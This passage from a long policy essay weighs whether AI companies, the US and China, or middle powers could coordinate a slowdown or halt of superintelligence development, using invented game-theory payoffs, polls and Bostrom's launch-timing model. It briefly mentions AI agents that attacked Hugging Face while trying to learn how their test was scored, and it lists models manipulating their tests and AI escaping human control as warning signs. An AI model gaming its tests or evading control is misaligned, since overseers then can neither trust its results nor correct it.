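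Amodei defends being at the front by arguing that a careful leading company gets the others to raise their standards. He says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being in front also speeds up the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but thinks that even the best practices in the industry are "woefully inadequate". If so, a company that spreads them while hastening superintelligence does more harm than good. OpenAI quickly promised to copy Anthropic's evaluators, which supports Amodei's claim that companies imitate each other but doesn't show that the practices they imitate are enough.

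### An offer for the others to accept

Events in 2026 contradicted the strong claim that competition leaves companies no choice. Two leading companies held back some work without waiting for anyone. Their heads also agreed publicly, within a day, that everyone should slow down, so getting rivals to share a view of the danger isn't hopeless. The weaker claim, that no company will give up much by itself, fits the evidence well, because the stops lasted weeks and Anthropic dropped its promise of a longer one.

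The companies haven't yet made an agreement that limits their speed, so nobody knows whether one would hold. We also don't know whether evaluators would notice a secret training run, or whether investors would tolerate a year-long pause.

A company could test some of this by publishing a precise limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for research on more capable models. It would promise to keep to the limit as long as named rivals did the same and let evaluators confirm it. None of the four heads seems to have done so. Lawyers might worry that such an offer was an invitation to conspire, but the company could also address it to the government and ask for the limit to be made law. If the rivals refused, the company would lose very little, and the public would know which of the people calling for a slowdown had refused one.

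## Whether the United States and China would agree

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, and many people who call a halt impossible mean that China will never agree to one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this claim in September. Officials in Beijing, in turn, have their own reasons to doubt that the United States would stop.

### The same argument in two capitals

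In the American version of the argument, the country that wins the race to superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which Situational Awareness describes as "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". China is behind, so it would gain the most from an American pause, which would give it time to catch up. It might also promise to pause and continue in secret. An American president who proposed a halt would therefore get either a refusal or a false promise.

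The Chinese version applies the same reasoning to the Americans. The United States has the best models and restricts the sale of the chips China would need to match them. When the heads of American companies say that everyone should slow down, a Chinese official may take this as a request to stay behind permanently, made by rivals who could continue developing AI in secret. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that Washington fears slowing down will let China catch up, while Beijing fears it will leave China further behind.

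These are good reasons not to pause alone, but weaker reasons to expect a joint halt to fail, because neither side would catch up or pull ahead if both really stopped. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China dismissed the calls for a slowdown in September. But those calls came from American companies, and Washington rejected them too. Neither government seems to have publicly offered the other a mutual slowdown, so nobody has seen how either would answer.

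China's record on nuclear weapons points both ways. It has refused to cap its arsenal while the American and Russian ones are much larger, which suggests that it won't accept a limit that keeps it behind. Yet it signed the 1996 test ban after only 45 tests, when the United States had carried out more than a thousand. (It finished a last series of tests before signing, and neither country has ratified the treaty.)

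### What the American lead is worth

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Amodei's figure of six to twelve months is similar. Estimates like Epoch's compare released models, so they miss any that the leading companies haven't released.

China is probably further behind in making chips. Bessent told CNBC in November that it was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending his government's chip policy, so his estimate isn't neutral.

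A lead makes a country less willing to stop, but how much less depends on the danger. Take the invented values from the earlier game, in which winning is worth 100, losing 20, a joint halt 60 and extinction −900. If both countries race, the United States has a chance *w* of winning and the risk of extinction is *p*, then racing is worth

(1 − p)(20 + 80w) − 900p

to the United States. It prefers a joint halt when this is below 60, which happens when *p* is above (80w − 40)/(920 + 80w).

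| American chance of winning | Risk above which the US prefers a joint halt to a race |
|---|---|
| 50% | Any risk at all |
| 70% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 4% |

In this example, even a government certain of winning would prefer a joint halt if it put the risk above 4%. China, which is more likely to lose, would prefer a halt at any level of risk. The reluctant party is therefore the United States, whereas the usual argument assumes it is China.

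The result depends on a halt being equally good for both countries. If a halt left the United States with better AI than China, Chinese leaders might value it at only 30. If they also gave themselves a 30% chance of winning the race, they would want a halt only if the risk were above about 1.5%. They might therefore be more likely to accept a draft that let China share the benefits of existing American models than one that only stopped development.

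The lead also affects how much each side has to fear from cheating. A secret Chinese project would first have to make up seven months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped, while a secret American project could start from there. So if both countries could hide a project equally well, China would have more to fear. But a secret is probably easier to keep in China, where a whistleblower has no free press to turn to. Inspections would therefore have to satisfy China despite the American lead, and the United States despite Chinese secrecy.

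Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". That is plausible for testing and audits, but it would not be true of a pause lasting years, which could erase the United States' whole lead if China didn't join.

### What the two presidents agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in late September to set up a channel to discuss AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the channel as a formal dialogue, with the next session due in November.

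The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Three days later Trump ordered federal agencies to make the same change in official documents. American officials now usually mean AI in general when they say "super intelligence", so an agreement with China about "super intelligence" need not concern machines that surpass humans.

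The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the meeting differently. The next day, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Bessent said, more specifically, that both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is a short account of the meeting from China's state news agency. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account does not mention guardrails or military decisions.

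Trump may still be right about what Xi told him, since short official summaries leave a lot out. Human involvement in military decisions is close to Xi's own phrase about human control. It also extends Xi's November 2024 statement with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has published a text of the guardrails, so neither can show that the other has broken them.

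Trump had also told Pacific leaders on the day of the meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. The Trump administration apparently accepts some limits on how AI is used, as long as they don't affect how fast American companies build it.

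The mood between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen was friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The two are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Chips, models and bargaining chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The best chip China can buy under licence is still Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China tries to build its own supply chain.

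China is moving to restrict AI exports too. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse.

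American chip policy is also evidence of what Washington believes about superintelligence. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would license H200 sales to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the decision by arguing that the critics' fears depended on superintelligence being near. Its claim that AI progress had levelled off is badly out of date, but it was right about what the critics assumed. If Trump had expected superintelligence to decide the contest with China within a few years, he would hardly have let China buy chips for building it. The administration tightened restrictions in November 2026, which might mean that it now takes that possibility more seriously, but it could have done so for ordinary military reasons.

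Export controls could help an agreement or hinder it. They slow China down, which preserves the American lead, and the United States could offer to relax them in exchange for inspections. But relaxing them would give China the chips it would need to break a promise not to build superintelligence. Tariff cuts would be a safer offer. The two governments are already discussing cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side, mostly goods such as food and consumer products that would not help anyone train a model.

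The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. If it succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to track the world's supply through a few foreign firms. Beijing would also find an agreement somewhat less appealing if each friendly summit came with new restrictions. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to test the détente.

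### Does Beijing fear superintelligence?

On 16 November, the day of the new chip restrictions, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published a warning about AI. According to jacquesthibs, the article describes an "intelligence explosion" that might leave AI pursuing aims people never intended and endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks no Chinese outlet this authoritative has used stronger language about existential risk.

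Others are more cautious. They think the article may express only the journal's opinion, and they point out that it doesn't call for AI to slow down. The meaning of the key phrase, 智能爆发, is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst" rather than the runaway self-improvement that English speakers mean by an intelligence explosion.

Comparing the article with other texts from 2026 helps to show how unusual it was:

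| Date | Author or speaker | Main danger named |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Xi Jinping, opening the World AI Conference | AI escaping human control, and misuse |
| 24 July | An essay on *Qiushi*'s website | AI escaping human control, as a "real" risk |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Social instability through deepfakes and influence operations |
| 16 November | *Qiushi* | A threat to human survival |
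| 1 December | A provincial academy head, in People's Daily | A range of risks, including loss of control |

The July essay, 钟's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), asks who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. It treats the Hugging Face break-in as an example and blames American inattention to safety. It also insists that refusing to develop AI is never the answer. This follows Xi's line that AI should be a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) explains the phrase by saying that stability without speed is stagnation, and speed without stability is a gamble.

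Chen's essay in September came just after Amodei and others had called for a slowdown. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering". The minister did not mention extinction, but his six principal risks included the security of the political regime. Worrying about losing power to deepfakes would give the Party a reason to control AI tightly, but not to stop building more capable models.

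The cautious reading of the *Qiushi* article looks right so far. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (张, 2026), published in the People's Daily two weeks later, mentions loss of control alongside privacy, deepfakes and malicious use. It calls for countries to cooperate on risk assessment, safety testing and emergency response while protecting their own security and development. It does not warn about human survival or suggest slowing AI development.

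Still, some people in China also fear losing control of AI. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers there had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warned about. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a forum in July that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

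The *Qiushi* article could matter even if it changed no policy. Officials across the Party read the journal and know that their colleagues do, so those who privately worry about superintelligence now know that they can say so. American officials can read the article too. It is weak evidence of what Xi believes, but it weakens the argument that officials in Beijing cannot discuss the subject.

### Believing in AGI but not in superintelligence

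jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". In plain English, they are convinced that human-level AI is coming, but not that something far beyond it will follow. 彭 and 曾 (2026), in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a People's Daily interview with Zeng Yi, also contrasts attitudes to the two. People discuss AGI with enthusiasm, but they talk about superintelligence differently.

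Belief in AGI has reached China's official plans. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the new Five-Year Plan treats AGI as separate from general-purpose large models, whereas older documents used the same Chinese term loosely. The Chinese AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". But according to ChinaTalk, Chinese scientists generally don't picture software improving itself in a rapid loop, which is the process most American warnings are about.

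There are exceptions. Johnson (2025) quotes Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Yicai Global's August column *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026) says that leading institutions and companies around the world are turning their attention to superintelligence, but that many obstacles remain.

Generalising about "China" is also risky. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai where customers joke that the whole thing is a bubble. Qian advises anyone who asks whether China believes in AGI to first specify what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. A chief executive who is raising money, a scientist and a security minister may each mean something different by "AGI".

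If the observation is broadly right, it makes an agreement easier in one way, because a government that doesn't expect superintelligence has little to lose by renouncing it. In the worked example, a leader who valued winning at 100 would keep to a halt that the other side was keeping if the risk was above 4%. Valuing winning at 70 lowers that threshold to about 1%.

But such a leader also sees little danger, and may put the risk well below 1%. He would then have no reason to accept foreign inspectors or limits on training, and would wonder why the Americans were so keen on them. Under the limits, China would also have to give up some of the human-level AI that he wants and that its plans call for.

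Persuading Chinese leaders that superintelligence is possible might intensify the race before it made an agreement more likely. Situational Awareness predicts that China will become competitive once the Party "wakes up to AGI". If American officials describe superintelligence mainly as a weapon that would secure dominance for the century, they may persuade Beijing that it is valuable but not that it is dangerous. Chinese scientists who already fear loss of control are probably better placed to explain the danger.

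If Xi were convinced, he could act quickly. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. This shows that the government can restrain a valuable company at home, but not that it would restrain one competing with American rivals.

### Agreeing without trust

Some people think the two governments could make a useful agreement while remaining suspicious of each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that each side could get the assurance it needs without trusting the other.

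She would leave out most of what divides the two countries, such as censorship, surveillance and military uses, and cover only disasters that neither wants. She would also avoid negotiating a general speed limit. Instead, the governments would agree in advance on warning signs, and specified kinds of development would slow or pause when those signs appeared. Her examples include:

- a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself;
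- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual growth in the use of computing power; and
- methods that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and the consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the better choice. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. This pressure works on small economies that need foreign banks, but the United States and China are much harder to punish.

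Her idea of negotiating the brakes first is appealing because two governments may find it easier to accept a limit when neither knows whom it will hurt. But some of the signs may have appeared already. Amodei says that AI has been speeding up AI development since the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how their test was scored. If the agreement were in force today, the parties would probably be arguing about whether they had to brake. To avoid this, they would have to turn each sign into a number, and they would reopen much of the argument about speed when they chose the numbers.

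Zhang and Du regard the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma that neither government can escape by slowing down, and they recommend forms of cooperation that don't require a slowdown. Both countries have an interest in stopping an AI-driven cyberattack before it spreads through other countries and shared software, even if they don't trust each other or share their best models. Zhang and Du see a difficulty, though, because reporting a failure makes everyone safer but burdens whoever reports it and may show attackers where to strike.

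A channel for reporting accidents would be useful, and the dialogue agreed in September could provide one. The two sides might also learn from it how to exchange technical information, which a halt would require. The claim that slowing down is impossible is weaker. It assumes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, which isn't true if the risk of extinction is high enough. Governments that wrongly accept the claim and settle for making the race safer could miss a chance to end it. Even if the claim is right, better accident reports would do little about a superintelligence that nobody can control.

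The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before the September summit, also advises against dismissing the two leaders. Events have supported both points. Talk of catastrophe put AI near the top of the agenda, and within ten weeks the leaders had agreed on a channel and, if Bessent is right, on a rule about military decisions, but they hadn't agreed on anything that would slow any training run.

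### Countries that could act first

If the United States and China won't begin, other countries might. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group of middle powers make an agreement among themselves and use trade restrictions to push other countries to join. The more members the group had, the more it would cost a country to stay out.

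The United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons is a discouraging precedent. In 2017, 122 countries voted for it, and no country that has nuclear weapons has joined. But most of those 122 countries had nothing that a nuclear power needed, whereas anyone building advanced AI depends on suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. If all three countries refused to supply anyone building superintelligence, neither the United States nor China could easily replace those suppliers for years.

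Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would suffer heavily if they refused to supply chips and the machines that make them. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and the Dutch machines contain American parts, so the United States could retaliate by withdrawing military support or withholding parts. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so a refusal could slow a project that needed far more computing power but would not stop one that was nearly finished.

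It is also unclear whether middle powers want to stop anyone. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to work together so that they would not have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies. He was arguing for independence, and a country that wants independence may decide to build more AI of its own.

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, but Google and Meta did not. The agreement is modest. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines and no common limits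 on risk.

Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. A year is very short for a UN negotiation, though it may be long compared with the time left if AI is already speeding up its own development. Trump had rejected global regulation four days before Guterres's call. China says it wants the UN to play a central part in governing AI, so a UN text that China supports and the United States opposes is quite possible. Such a text would put some pressure on Washington, but it couldn't halt the leading companies.

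### What the public wants

American politicians who say they can't slow AI down rarely claim that voters would object. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in 2026, and earlier polls with quite different wordings also found support for slower progress.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of respondents said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. The wording made the tradeoff explicit, so respondents weren't simply approving of safety. But the question combined AI safety with the security of personal data, which many people care about for reasons unrelated to extinction.

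In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, asked Americans about superintelligence more directly. 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who would accept it once it was proven safe, but both groups would object to building it now.

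The Chinese public seems much warmer towards AI than the American public. In an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole. People can also like today's products and still fear superintelligence, so the survey is little evidence of how Chinese people would react to a halt that let them keep the AI they already use.

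These polls suggest that American leaders have more room to slow down than they are using. They are weaker evidence of how voters would behave under pressure, because none of the wordings above mentions China, and opponents of a halt would bring it up repeatedly. Voters would also weigh AI against prices, jobs and immigration. A pollster could learn more by asking Americans whether they would support a halt if China accepted the same inspections, and then whether they would still support it given a one-in-ten chance that China was cheating.

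## Whether poor odds are a reason not to try

Some people accept that someone will eventually build superintelligence but disagree that people should stop resisting it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it long enough for the world to be ready.

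### Break-even odds

Whether a long shot is worth taking depends on what failure costs. Let r be the risk of extinction if nobody attempts to coordinate, and s the risk if an attempt succeeds. A failed attempt may make things worse, so let the risk after failure be r + h. If the chance of success is c, the overall risk of trying is

cs + (1 − c)(r + h),

which is lower than r when

c > h/(r − s + h).

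Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% if no one tries to coordinate and 5% if coordination succeeds. If a failed attempt would raise the risk by one percentage point, to 21%, trying lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of success is above about 6%. If failure would add five points, the chance must be above 25%. If failure would add nothing, any chance of success lowers the risk. These figures are invented, and they leave out the downsides of delay.

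The odds needed also depend on how dangerous superintelligence is:

| Risk without an attempt | Risk after success | Odds needed if failure adds 1 point | Odds needed if failure adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 50% | 83% |
| 20% | 5% | 6% | 25% |
| 90% | 20% | 1.4% | 7% |

The bottom row shows how MIRI can sensibly campaign for a treaty that it considers very unlikely. The top row shows that someone who sees little danger can sensibly refuse to try even when the odds are fairly good. When such a person says that coordination isn't worth attempting because it will fail, their view may depend more on their low estimate of the danger than on their low estimate of success.

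People are already campaigning for a slowdown, so nobody has to decide whether there should be a campaign. Whether a newcomer should join depends on how much their work would raise the chance of success and how much harm it would add if the campaign failed.

### How much harm a failed attempt could do

Someone who gives coordination a 7% chance, and accepts the 20% and 5% above, should support an attempt only if failure would add less than about 1.1 percentage points to the risk. For people who expect failure, the decision therefore depends heavily on h. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned about extinction from AI for decades, but his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some supporters of pacing share the worry. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* warned that "a bad implementation can make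 things worse".

If only the most careful developers slow down, less careful ones may overtake them. A campaign for an agreement need not cause this, because developers can offer to stop on the condition that their rivals do too. Lifland would take more of a risk by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiating. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. A three-month pause that led to nothing would use up nearly half of a lead of about seven months. Losing those months would increase the risk of extinction only if the leader would have used them to build superintelligence more safely than its rival.

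Chips and ideas could accumulate during a pause and make later progress abrupt. Suppose a three-year pause covers only large training runs. If the number of AI chips doubles each year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers will end the pause with 8 times as many chips and 27 times the efficiency. Their next models could use 216 times as much effective computing power as the last ones, and nobody would have experience with models in between.

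Even after such a jump, AI would be no more advanced than it would have been on that date without the pause. Governments could also limit chip production and research, and relax the limit on training in stages. But they can do this gradually only if they end the pause deliberately. If it collapses, everyone may start training at once. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has this weakness. Governments would order a temporary pause, and could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on running existing models. This is simple and lets companies keep earning money, but their chips would be ready for training as soon as the order lapsed.

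Bostrom also thinks a pause could drive research underground or to less scrupulous developers. If governments exempted national security, the work might move to the military, which would have less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. A secret project would at least be smaller and slower than today's open race, because it would have fewer chips and could not recruit freely. An international agreement that covered militaries would prevent the work from moving there, but militaries are also the hardest to inspect.

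Finally, if campaigners predict disaster too early and none comes, fewer people may listen to them next time. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The companies carried on and no catastrophe followed, yet in September 2026 Amodei and the heads of three rival companies publicly supported slowing down. Perhaps they would have done so sooner if nobody had called for a pause in 2023, but the early call clearly didn't make later ones hopeless.

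Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign could do some good, by making the world prepare more seriously and by leading to more funding for AI safety as a more acceptable alternative to a pause. In that case h could be negative, and trying would reduce the risk whatever the odds of success.

Most of the serious harms come from pauses that begin and then fail. If negotiations fail before anyone has stopped, no chips have piled up and no careful developer has lost its lead. If nine failures in ten came at this early stage and added half a point each, while the tenth added five points, h would average about one point. These numbers are only a guess, but they suggest that critics who cite the worst kind of failure should also say how likely it is.

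### The power of an enforcer

Even a successful halt could be dangerous, because somebody would need the power to track chips, enter data centres and restrict what researchers do. Bostrom fears that these powers could push the world towards totalitarianism. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, supports building the tools to slow AI down, but concedes that they would give some group of people a way to steer part of the world's future, and that there are reasons to worry about this.

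Bostrom adds that a worldwide halt might never end, since no country would be left where development could continue. Leaders might also keep postponing the day it resumes. He compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer.

Suppose a permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction, and a successful halt carries a 5% risk of one. The total risk after success then rises from 5% to 10%. The odds of success needed to justify trying rise from 6% to 9% if failure adds one percentage point of risk, or from 25% to 33% if it adds five. If the risk of tyranny were 15%, success would be no improvement, and no odds of success would justify trying.

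Five points seems high for inspectors who watch a few chip factories and some large data centres. But their powers would probably have to grow as algorithms improved, and a ban on research also restricts what people may publish. Governments could make the agreement lapse unless they renewed it every few years, which would help against both tyranny and an endless halt, but a rival could prepare to race on the renewal date.

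Refusing to coordinate could also concentrate power. If superintelligence obeyed the company or government that built it, that builder could have far more power than any inspector, with no treaty to restrain it.

Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no enforcer. A developer that is ahead when AGI becomes possible could spend its lead on extra precautions, and the pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. He admits that leads are now only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks both countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. People call this kind of agreement impossible, even though it would be much shorter than a halt of decades.

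### Lives lost while cures wait

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, many people would die during a long halt from diseases AI could have cured.

Bostrom tries to measure this loss. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and points out that 170,000 people die every day. His analysis counts only the interests of people alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

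If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never, and launching it carried a risk x of killing everyone, launching would lengthen the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

In reality people can also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. In Bostrom's model, waiting a year costs the life of one person in 40, and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. Take a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each had an 80% chance of a very long life, so the loss is also about two points. At a 50% risk the gain from waiting is about five points and the loss only about one, so waiting is clearly better. *Optimal Timing for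 Superintelligence* gives these as the best times to launch:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom then adds several complications. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the eight months in the table become 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. He thinks safety research would go fastest just after AGI became available, because researchers could then study the real system. In many versions of his model, the best choice is therefore to reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".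 He says the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

These results support a halt under some assumptions. By Bostrom's own formula, someone who puts the risk above 90%, as MIRI does, and thinks research could remove a tenth of it each year should wait about 15 years.

The formula also overstates the harm of short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the people alive, but Bostrom's formula uses a constant annual death rate of 2.5%. At the current rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about eleven years instead of eight months. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but even a rate of 1% gives a best delay of nearly nine years.

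The break-even calculation can also include people who would die during a halt. Suppose that 1% of people die each year and that a successful superintelligence would end nearly all deaths at once. Launching now at a 20% risk of extinction would leave 80% of today's people alive on average. Launching after a ten-year halt, at a 5% risk, would leave about 86%. The halt would then raise expected survival by six percentage points rather than 15. To break even, an attempt at a halt would need a 14% chance of success rather than 6% if failure adds one point to the risk, and 46% rather than 25% if it adds five. If a successful halt lasted more than about 17 years, more of today's people would die during it than it would save.

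That calculation still leaves out everyone who isn't born yet. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this omission, which he finds especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work stressed the value of future generations. He also thinks most people wouldn't accept a large risk of dying soon in exchange for a thousand years of life, and that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Another critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a small chance of immortality. Bostrom replied to critics that he doesn't consider this the correct moral view overall, but that it may be part of a more plausible one.

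Counting future generations makes waiting much more attractive. The main danger of waiting is then that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares this danger with the risk from AI and finds that AI risks of a few percent could still be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish people who want to survive should accept more. If the other dangers add up to 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting lowers the total risk of extinction until the AI risk is down to about 1%, which takes 28 years.

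A halt need not stop medical progress either. The MIRI draft would leave medical AI legal, and if narrower systems found some of the cures, fewer people would die because of the delay. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a much longer wait. In his example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years, after which waiting 50 years might harm people no more than waiting ten does now.

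### When pessimism makes itself true

In the earlier example of an assurance game, a government that put the risk of extinction at 10% would hold if it thought its rival was at least 37.5% likely to hold too. Suppose two such governments each think the other is 45% likely to hold, so both do. If experts then persuade them that the chance is only 30%, both will race, and the experts will seem to have been right.

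With more actors, one change of mind can matter even more. In a group of five companies, one might slow down whatever the others do, a second if at least one other has, a third if at least two have, and so on. All five would end up slowing down. But if the first company becomes discouraged and decides to wait for another to slow down, none of them will.

Pessimism has this effect only if the actors want to hold when others do, their expectations are close to the point where they would change their minds, and they listen to the forecaster. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause, he also told Beijing that America probably wouldn't. Amodei has similar influence when he calls a pause infeasible, because he runs one of the companies that would have to take part, while an anonymous commenter who says the same thing changes very little.

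In other situations, urging people to be hopeful doesn't improve the odds. Confidence doesn't remove the incentive to defect in a prisoner's dilemma or help inspectors find a hidden data centre. Unjustified confidence can also be dangerous, because a government that stops development while its rival secretly continues may be worse off than if both had raced.

A forecaster can be both honest and encouraging. "A halt will never happen" leaves out how much the result depends on what people expect. It would be more accurate, and less discouraging, to say something like "5% if each government expects the others to cheat, and 40% if inspections give them good reason not to expect it". Inspections can also raise confidence without anyone exaggerating.

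### How much coordination the other plans need

People who give up on an agreement usually recommend something else. Their plans need less coordination, but rarely none:

| Plan | When it needs little coordination | What it needs otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Solve alignment in time | The solution comes quickly and costs almost nothing to use | Rivals who wait for the solution and then use it |
| Let one careful developer win | The leader is far ahead and nobody can steal or sabotage its work | Rivals who accept its victory, or force to stop them |
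| Build defences | The danger is people misusing limited AI | Builders everywhere who stay below the level that defences can handle |

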